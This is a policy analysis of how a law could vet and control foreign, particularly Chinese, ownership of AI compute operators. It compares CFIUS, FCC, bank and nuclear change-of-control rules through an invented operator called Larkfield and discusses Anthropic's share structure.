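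Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in China through local companies that hold the licenses and run the facilities. Sinnet operates Amazon's data centers in Beijing, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's cloud. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet some of its equipment for up to 2 billion yuan to comply with Chinese law. The arrangement gave China control of the operator, but China still depended on an American supplier for the technology.

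In April 2024, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started a pilot program that lifted the limits on foreign ownership of data centers and several related services in parts of Beijing and Shanghai, in Shenzhen and on the island of Hainan. The ministry approved the first 13 foreign-backed companies in early 2025, including units of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom. These companies still need Chinese licenses and must follow Chinese data rules. China can also review foreign takeovers of important technology companies under its security rules.

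American supporters of a ban can cite this history to argue for reciprocity. That argument is reasonable in a trade negotiation but weak on security, because a Chinese state company that owned an operator in Texas would be just as able to steal a model even if China opened every data center to foreign buyers.

### A flat bar or a test of state control

The best reason for barring all Chinese owners is that outsiders can seldom tell which ones the state controls. Carlsson argued that a Chinese company would find a state request hard to refuse, whatever the intelligence law says. Formal ownership is also a poor guide to state control. A state-backed investor owns only 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China, but that stake came with a board seat. The evidence a regulator would need is mostly in China, where the new rules on supply-chain investigations could make it risky for a company to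 hand it over.

A ban would also spare regulators from writing agreements they can't enforce. CFIUS gave up on reaching an agreement with MineOne, and the government gave up on one with TikTok after years of negotiation. The ban would cost little money if, as seems likely, Chinese investors already avoid American data centers because they expect to be refused.

Opponents reply that "Chinese" covers people with very different relationships to the Chinese government. Two enforcement cases in Arkansas show the difference. In October 2023 the state ordered Syngenta, a Swiss seed company owned by a Chinese state group, to sell 160 acres of farmland. Two months later the governor's office announced the referral of Chen's company. The Chinese government can replace Syngenta's managers, but nothing in the court's account of Chen's life suggests that it has any power over him. A test of state control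 would distinguish the two cases.

In the *Brief of Racial Justice Centers, Affinity Bar and Professional Associations* (2025), civil-rights groups and bar associations urged the Eighth Circuit to uphold the injunction. Cuison-Villazor and Goshorn (2025), in *Civil Rights Groups File Amicus Brief in 8th Circuit*, report the criticism that Arkansas's laws discriminate by race and national origin and conflict with federal immigration law. They call the laws "alien land laws," the name for the statutes that California and other states used against Japanese farmers from 1913. Besides Chen, a second mine owner, Steven Li, has also sued the state and calls Act 174 discriminatory, according to Arkansas Business.

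Supporters of a bar can answer that citizenship and domicile are not race. Texas exempts American citizens, permanent residents and companies they control, so Chen could buy land there. This is a good answer to the objection that the law itself treats Chinese Americans as foreigners, but it doesn't fully address the harm that enforcement can do. Chen was a citizen throughout, and the announcement of an investigation was enough to hurt his business. A compute law could reduce that danger by requiring evidence of a current foreign tie before the regulator opens a case, and by keeping the case confidential until the regulator has found something.

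A workable middle position would presume that companies with headquarters in China, and Chinese state bodies, answer to the Chinese government unless they prove otherwise. Individuals would face no such presumption, and the regulator would examine their debts, jobs and agreements. A lawyer whom 高 interviewed advises Chinese companies in Europe to make their investments less threatening by taking passive minority stakes, keeping away from sensitive customers and data, letting a local team run the site, and talking to regulators early. An investor who follows this advice gives up most of the powers that would worry a compute regulator.

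### A 4% stake and a 30% stake

Existing rules differ widely in how they treat the same Chinese investor. None was written for frontier compute. The 4% holder in the table is assumed to have no special rights.

| Rule | 4% | 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas's Act 174, for cryptocurrency mines | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| FCC foreign-adversary rule, for license holders | Not presumed to give control | Presumed to give control |
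| Florida's power-supply law, for large facilities | Not presumed to give control | Presumed to give control |
| West Virginia's land law, for businesses that own property | Allowed | Allowed unless the investor runs the business |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule, if the investor is under sanctions | Company not blocked | Company not blocked |

The suspended Affiliates Rule draws its line at 50% too, so it would also miss both stakes.

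A fit-and-proper test would normally cover an investor with a 30% stake but not one with 4%, because the usual threshold is 10%. A private Chinese company with a clean record could pass on honesty, competence and finances. The company would probably fail if the test also took into account the orders its home government might give, as Ofcom did with RT. The law should specify in advance whether such orders count, because otherwise the regulator would be setting national policy on China case by case.

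The effect of a fixed limit depends on the percentage chosen. A 0% limit would make both stakes illegal, and any listed cloud company would break the law whenever a prohibited investor bought a single share. A 10% limit on Chinese holders would allow the smaller stake and prohibit the larger one, which is about right for an operator. The rule would also need to limit vetoes and board seats, as France does.

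Under case-by-case review, the reviewer would approve the 4% stake on condition that the investor reports any new rights. For a 30% stake in an operator, the reviewer would look at who holds the other 70% and whether the investor also supplies equipment or software. Conditions might be enough if an American founder held a majority and the investor gave up its voting rights. But they would require permanent supervision, which the America First policy discourages, so the reviewer would probably refuse. A 30% stake in a landlord that owns only an empty building would have a better chance of approval.

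A government that ignored ownership would admit both the 4% investor and the 30% investor, and rely on guards, access logs and inspections for security. That is sensible for the 4% investor, who has no power over these safeguards. But the 30% investor may be the largest shareholder, with enough votes to choose the people who manage the guards and keep the logs. If those people answered to Beijing, inspectors might not find out until the model weights had been stolen.

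None of this would justify rejecting someone like Chen as a 30% owner. He is an American citizen, and the regulator should ask him what it asks anyone else with a stake that large: where the money came from, who else has a claim on the shares, and whether anyone abroad can tell him what to do.

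## How approval of a change of control would work

Control of an operator can change after a regulator has vetted its owners and granted the license, so a compute law has to specify which deals and events need approval. It also has to provide for the machines to keep running while the regulator decides.

Larkfield is an invented operator whose shares trade on a US stock exchange. A US fund owns 45%, a Gulf sovereign wealth fund 24% and the public 23%. A smaller US fund owns the other 8%, and a Chinese partner supplied 30% of that fund's money. The Gulf fund now agrees to buy 7% of Larkfield from the larger US fund and to receive a board seat. In this example, each share has one vote, and neither the larger US fund nor the public shareholders include any foreign investors.

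| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fund | 45% | 38% |
| Gulf fund | 24% | 31% |
| Small fund | 8% | 8% |
| Public | 23% | 23% |
| Chinese partner's equity, through the small fund | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Chinese partner's votes, through the small fund | 2.4% or 8% | 2.4% or 8% |
| All foreign equity | 26.4% | 33.4% |
| All foreign votes | 26.4% or 32% | 33.4% or 39% |

The Chinese partner has 30% of 8%, or 2.4%, of Larkfield's equity. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), it also has 2.4% of the votes if the small fund's agreement keeps it out of management, and 8% if not. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) explains that the higher figure indicates potential influence and is not a finding of control.

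The deal makes the small fund more powerful even though it doesn't buy or sell anything, so a regulator that looked only at the buyer would miss the change. Before the sale, the US fund could outvote the Gulf fund and the small fund together by 45% to 32%. Afterwards, together they have 39% against the US fund's 38%, so they win if public shareholders don't vote or split evenly.

### Which thresholds the purchase crosses

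No existing rule specifically covers compute operators, so the next table treats Larkfield as if it were a bank, a broadcaster or an AI developer. For the French SecNumCloud caps, "foreign" here means non-American. As written, the caps would also exclude the US fund.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US bank law: presumed control at 10%, control at 25% | Gulf fund presumed to have control | Gulf fund has control |
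| EU bank law: approval at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% | Gulf fund above 20% | Gulf fund above 30% |
| FCC: 20% limit on direct foreign ownership | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| FCC: review above 25% foreign ownership of a parent company | Above 25% | Above 25% |
| FCC: 10% presumption for foreign adversaries | Chinese partner below 10% | Chinese partner below 10% |
| SecNumCloud: 24% cap for one foreign holder | Gulf fund exactly at the cap | Gulf fund over the cap |
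| SecNumCloud: 39% cap for all foreign holders | Within the cap | Within the cap, by nothing at all if the partner has 8% |
| CFIUS: mandatory filing at 25% for state-backed investors | No | Yes, if Larkfield is a sensitive business |
| Securities law: disclosure above 5% | All three funds | All three funds, with an update from the Gulf fund |
| New York: disclosure at 50% for listed AI developers | Nobody | Nobody |

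The purchase crosses the American and EU bank thresholds, the French cap on a single holder, and the CFIUS filing threshold. It doesn't cross the FCC's limits, because foreign ownership already exceeded them before the deal.

Crossing an ownership threshold doesn't always trigger a new review. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the bank test, an investor approved to control a bank can generally buy more shares without filing again. So if the Gulf fund got approval when it first passed 10%, it could go to 31% or 90% without another notice, leaving aside the separate statute on companies that buy banks. If it had avoided review by promising to be passive, it would have to file now. EU law is stricter because an investor needs separate approval for each threshold it crosses.

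The FCC falls in between, because it can approve stakes of up to 49.99% in advance. A compute regulator could do the same with a lower ceiling. For example, it could approve the Gulf fund for up to 24.9% with no board seat. The fund would then need a new decision to exceed that ceiling or take a seat.

Investors can easily restructure to avoid the CFIUS threshold. According to the eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a filing becomes mandatory only if a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. Suppose the Gulf state owns 75% of a holding company, which owns 51% of the company buying Larkfield's shares. CFIUS treats the holding company as owning all of the buyer, so the state is deemed to hold 75%. If the holding company owns 49% instead, CFIUS multiplies the two stakes and gets 36.75%. This rule would then not require the fund to file, though CFIUS could still review the deal.

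### Which events should need approval

Nuclear law has the broadest wording. Under the eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, nobody may transfer control of a reactor license, voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, without the NRC's written consent. This covers nearly every change of control, but investors would still want to know when a purchase amounts to control.

A compute law could combine the two approaches by requiring approval when a holding reaches 10%, 25% or 50%, and for any other event that gives someone control. A board seat, a veto, access to customers' information, or the power to choose the heads of security should also require approval, whatever the size of the holding. Under these rules, the Gulf fund would need approval for both the share purchase and the board seat, and it would still need approval for the board seat if it dropped the share purchase.

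CFIUS already looks at changes in rights. In an example from the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, a fund buys 10% of an American business and appoints a director. Its American manager is of a kind that exempts the fund from filing. But one of the fund's foreign partners receives the company's non-public technical information, so that partner's indirect stake does require a filing. The Chinese partner in the small fund would be in the same position if Larkfield developed controlled technology and someone gave the partner the plans for it, even though the partner's stake would still be only 2.4%.

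An investor's stake can grow without a purchase if the company buys back shares. If Larkfield had bought 4% of its shares from the public and canceled them before the deal, the Gulf fund's stake would have risen from 24% to exactly 25%. Bank law gives an investor 90 days to file after a buyback it had no reason to expect. That seems fair to the investor, and a compute regulator could prevent harm in the meantime by freezing the votes above the threshold.

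### Waiting for the regulator

Approval should come before closing, since nobody can recover a stolen model afterwards. Delaying this deal would also do little harm, because another shareholder is selling the 7% stake, so Larkfield receives no money from the sale, and its chips keep working during the review. A delay would do more harm if Larkfield were issuing new shares to pay for its next building.

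If the regulator doesn't respond, whether the buyer can close depends on which existing system the law copies. The buyer of a bank may close when the review period runs out, but the buyer of a nuclear reactor must wait for the NRC's written consent. CFIUS requires the parties to a mandatory filing to submit it at least 30 days before closing, but that rule doesn't make them wait for clearance. If they close first, CFIUS could later order them to undo the deal.

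An overworked regulator can let in a dangerous owner by accident if silence means yes, and can block a deal without giving a reason that anyone could challenge in court if silence means no. If the regulator missed its deadline, a compute law could instead let the Gulf fund pay for its 7% and collect the profits, but not vote those shares or fill the board seat until it had written approval. The fund could also ask a court to order a decision.

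The parties would need rules for the period before approval. They could sign a contract conditional on approval, arrange financing and tell their shareholders. The Gulf fund should not receive security plans or customers' schedules during due diligence, or have a say in running Larkfield before closing. Purchase agreements often let a buyer block large contracts or new debt between signing and closing, to protect the value of what it is buying. At a compute operator, such a clause could give the buyer control before the regulator had finished its review.

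The regulator would probably approve the 31% in this deal on conditions. The fund's director would stay out of discussions about individual customers, and the Gulf fund and the small fund would each state in writing that they had no agreement to vote together. The regulator would also ask for the small fund's partnership agreement, because the Chinese partner's position now matters more.

### Stock-market listings and Anthropic's single share

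Listing a company loosens New York's disclosure rule for AI developers but makes the American bank test stricter. While Larkfield was private, a new 24% holder would not have been presumed to control it, because the US fund held more. Once the shares are registered, the presumption applies to anyone whose purchase brings their stake to 10% or more.

Founders also tend to rewrite the voting rules when their company goes public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its listing, shows that a percentage of the equity can be a poor guide to control. Anthropic is mainly an AI developer, but an operator could adopt the same structure.

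| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds one share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
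| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. At that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

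A regulator that judged control by equity would start with the largest financial investors, who have little power. It could overlook the trust, which chooses most of the directors but owns no economic interest. If Larkfield had issued a share like Anthropic's Class F, the Gulf fund's 31% of the ordinary shares would carry only 15.5% of the votes.

Control can also change without anyone buying a share, so a founder's resignation could matter more to a regulator than a billion-dollar stock sale. Anthropic's founders have a special share that disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days. An investor with 20% of the Class A shares would have about 10% of the votes on most matters before that and 20% afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

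A change of trustees can also affect who controls a company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), existing trustees elect their successors for one-year terms, and the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A regulator would therefore need to read the agreement to learn who can remove whom. The FCC now requires license holders to name the trustees behind large stakes when they ask it to approve foreign ownership. A compute license could also require approval of new trustees who can choose a majority of the board.

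Nonvoting shares also need some attention. Anthropic's Class N shares, for example, generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A regulator that ignored a business partner's nonvoting stake might later find that a new investor had bought it and gained voting rights.

A simpler legal test would be who can choose the board, dismiss the chief executive and change the company's charter. Equity percentages would still be useful for deciding who has to file, as long as they are not the only trigger.

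### The sale of a distant parent

Suppose a Singaporean group buys the company that manages the US fund. Larkfield's list of shareholders stays the same, but a foreign company now decides how to vote 38% of the shares. The list would also stay the same if the Singaporean group later sold the manager to a Chinese buyer. CFIUS can review such a resale if the 38% stake gives control, because *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes deals in which one foreign owner passes control of an American business to another.

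Larkfield may not find out about the sale in time. The FCC's safe harbor covers accidental breaches of this kind, but the license holder must file a complete new petition, not just details of the new owner. A compute law could go further and put the main duty on the buyer, which knows what it is buying. If the buyer completed the purchase without approval, its votes in Larkfield would be void. Larkfield's only duty would be to report the sale within a few days of learning about it.

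### When the operator can't pay its lenders

Operators borrow heavily, so a default may be the most likely way for a license to end up with someone the regulator has never vetted. A lender can usually seize the chips or the shares, whichever the borrower pledged.

In nuclear law, the NRC's *Creditor regulations* let anyone take a mortgage on a reactor without prior approval. But a lender may not take possession until the NRC has issued it a license or transferred the existing one. The same restriction applies to court-appointed receivers and to anyone who buys the reactor in a foreclosure sale. A bank can therefore lend against a reactor fairly safely, but it will need an approved operator before it can run the plant.

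The rule would suit data centers with one addition. A lender could remove a rack of chips overnight, which it could not do with a reactor, so the license should require the operator or the lender to erase customers' data before any equipment leaves the site and to give the regulator enough notice to send an inspector.

Lenders would object to a long review, because the chips would lose value in the meantime. The lender and the regulator could avoid most of that loss by choosing a standby operator when Larkfield takes out the loan. After a default, the standby operator would take over the machines under its own license and keep serving the customers, whose payments would go towards the debt.

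Bank law offers a useful model for pledged shares. A lender that seizes a bank's shares for an unpaid debt has 90 days afterwards to notify the Federal Reserve. An investor who buys the loan after the default doesn't get those 90 days. The Federal Reserve presumes that the investor is acquiring the shares themselves, so the investor may have to file in advance. The distinction makes sense because the investor may well want the bank, rather than repayment as the original lender did. A rule for compute should also bar the original lender from voting the shares during the 90 days.

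CFIUS generally won't review a foreign loan when the parties sign it. According to FindLaw's copy of the lending rule, CFIUS accepts a filing only once a default or similar event makes it likely that the lender will gain control or certain sensitive rights. It then considers whether a lender in the ordinary business of lending has arranged for Americans to run the company. The rule exempts some seizures by groups of banks, for example if the foreign banks can't act without the consent of most of the American ones. A loan that comes with a share of the profits or a board seat can count as an investment from the start.

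CFIUS avoids reviewing thousands of harmless loans by waiting until a borrower has defaulted or is about to. A compute regulator would oversee far fewer companies, so it could read the largest loan agreements when the operator signs them, while the parties still have time to change the terms.

### Deaths, sanctions and new tenants

If the company that manages the US fund has a single owner and she dies, her heirs gain power over 38% of Larkfield, and the regulator can't demand approval in advance. Bank law gives heirs 90 days to report what they have inherited. A stricter broadcasting rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control*, requires prompt notice to the FCC when a person who controls a license holder dies or becomes legally incapable, and an application for consent to the transfer within 30 days. A compute law could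 copy the 30-day deadline and let an independent executor vote the shares until the regulator has vetted the heirs.

If the Treasury sanctioned the Gulf fund, Larkfield itself would not be blocked under the 50 percent rule, because the fund owns only 31% of it. But the fund's shares would be frozen, so it could not sell them without the Treasury's permission, even if the compute regulator had ordered it to. The two agencies would have to issue the order and the permission together.

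If the regulator canceled the sanctioned Gulf fund's 31% of the votes, the US fund's 38% would become a 55% majority of the remainder. Telling the Gulf fund to vote in proportion to the other shareholders, as passive investors in banks do with some of their shares, would have the same effect. An independent trustee who voted the 31% on the merits would avoid this.

A new main tenant can shift influence over Larkfield without changing its ownership. Suppose the Gulf fund controls an AI developer that rents 70% of Larkfield's chips. The fund could then threaten to withdraw most of Larkfield's revenue, which would give it more influence than its votes do. Customers come and go too often for the regulator to approve each one, and most pose no such risk. Larkfield could report any customer that takes more than a quarter of its capacity, and seek approval only if the contract gives the customer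 power over operations or the customer shares an owner with a large shareholder.

### Trustees, temporary approval and forced sale

Germany used a trustee in 2022 to stop unvetted owners from taking over essential infrastructure. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, owned important gas trading and storage businesses. Shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom tried to transfer the subsidiary to little-known Russian companies without the approval that German investment law required. The economy ministry said it was unclear who was behind those companies. On April 4, the ministry made the federal network regulator trustee, giving it the shareholders' voting rights and the power to replace managers. The business kept supplying gas, and the German government took ownership of it that November.

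A data center's trustee would need to understand data centers, so the regulator should approve a few candidates in advance. Otherwise, a court might appoint an insolvency specialist who has never had to protect model weights. Trustees can also serve long term. CFIUS exempts some investments in critical technology from mandatory filing if the foreign owner holds them through a company with a security clearance and an approved voting trust, proxy agreement or similar arrangement.

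Sometimes the regulator only needs a temporary arrangement while it makes a final decision. The FCC can grant special temporary authority, usually for up to 180 days, to keep a station on the air while it considers a longer-term solution. The Federal Reserve can shorten or waive the public comment period on a bank purchase if delay would seriously threaten the bank. A temporary compute license could let Larkfield's standby operator take over on the day of a default. The license should bar the operator from replacing the heads of security or giving the new owner access to the machines, because the regulator might still refuse the permanent license.

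If the regulator refuses approval, the owner has to sell. A short deadline weakens the owner's bargaining position because bidders know it must sell quickly, but a long one leaves an unsuitable owner in place. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulation Y*, a company that seizes bank shares for an unpaid debt has two years to sell them before they count towards making it a bank holding company, and the Board can extend that period. MineOne, which owned a cryptocurrency mine near a missile base, had only 120 days to sell. If a trustee voted the shares and the owner were barred from the building, a compute regulator could allow a year or more.

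Even that may not be enough. Germany put the German business of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the same kind of trusteeship in September 2022, and three years later Rosneft still owned the shares. Any buyer of the Gulf fund's 31% would also need vetting, and would have to pay $15.5 billion if Larkfield were worth $50 billion. The trustee could instead sell the stake to four or more unrelated investors with less than 10% each, none of whom would normally need approval.
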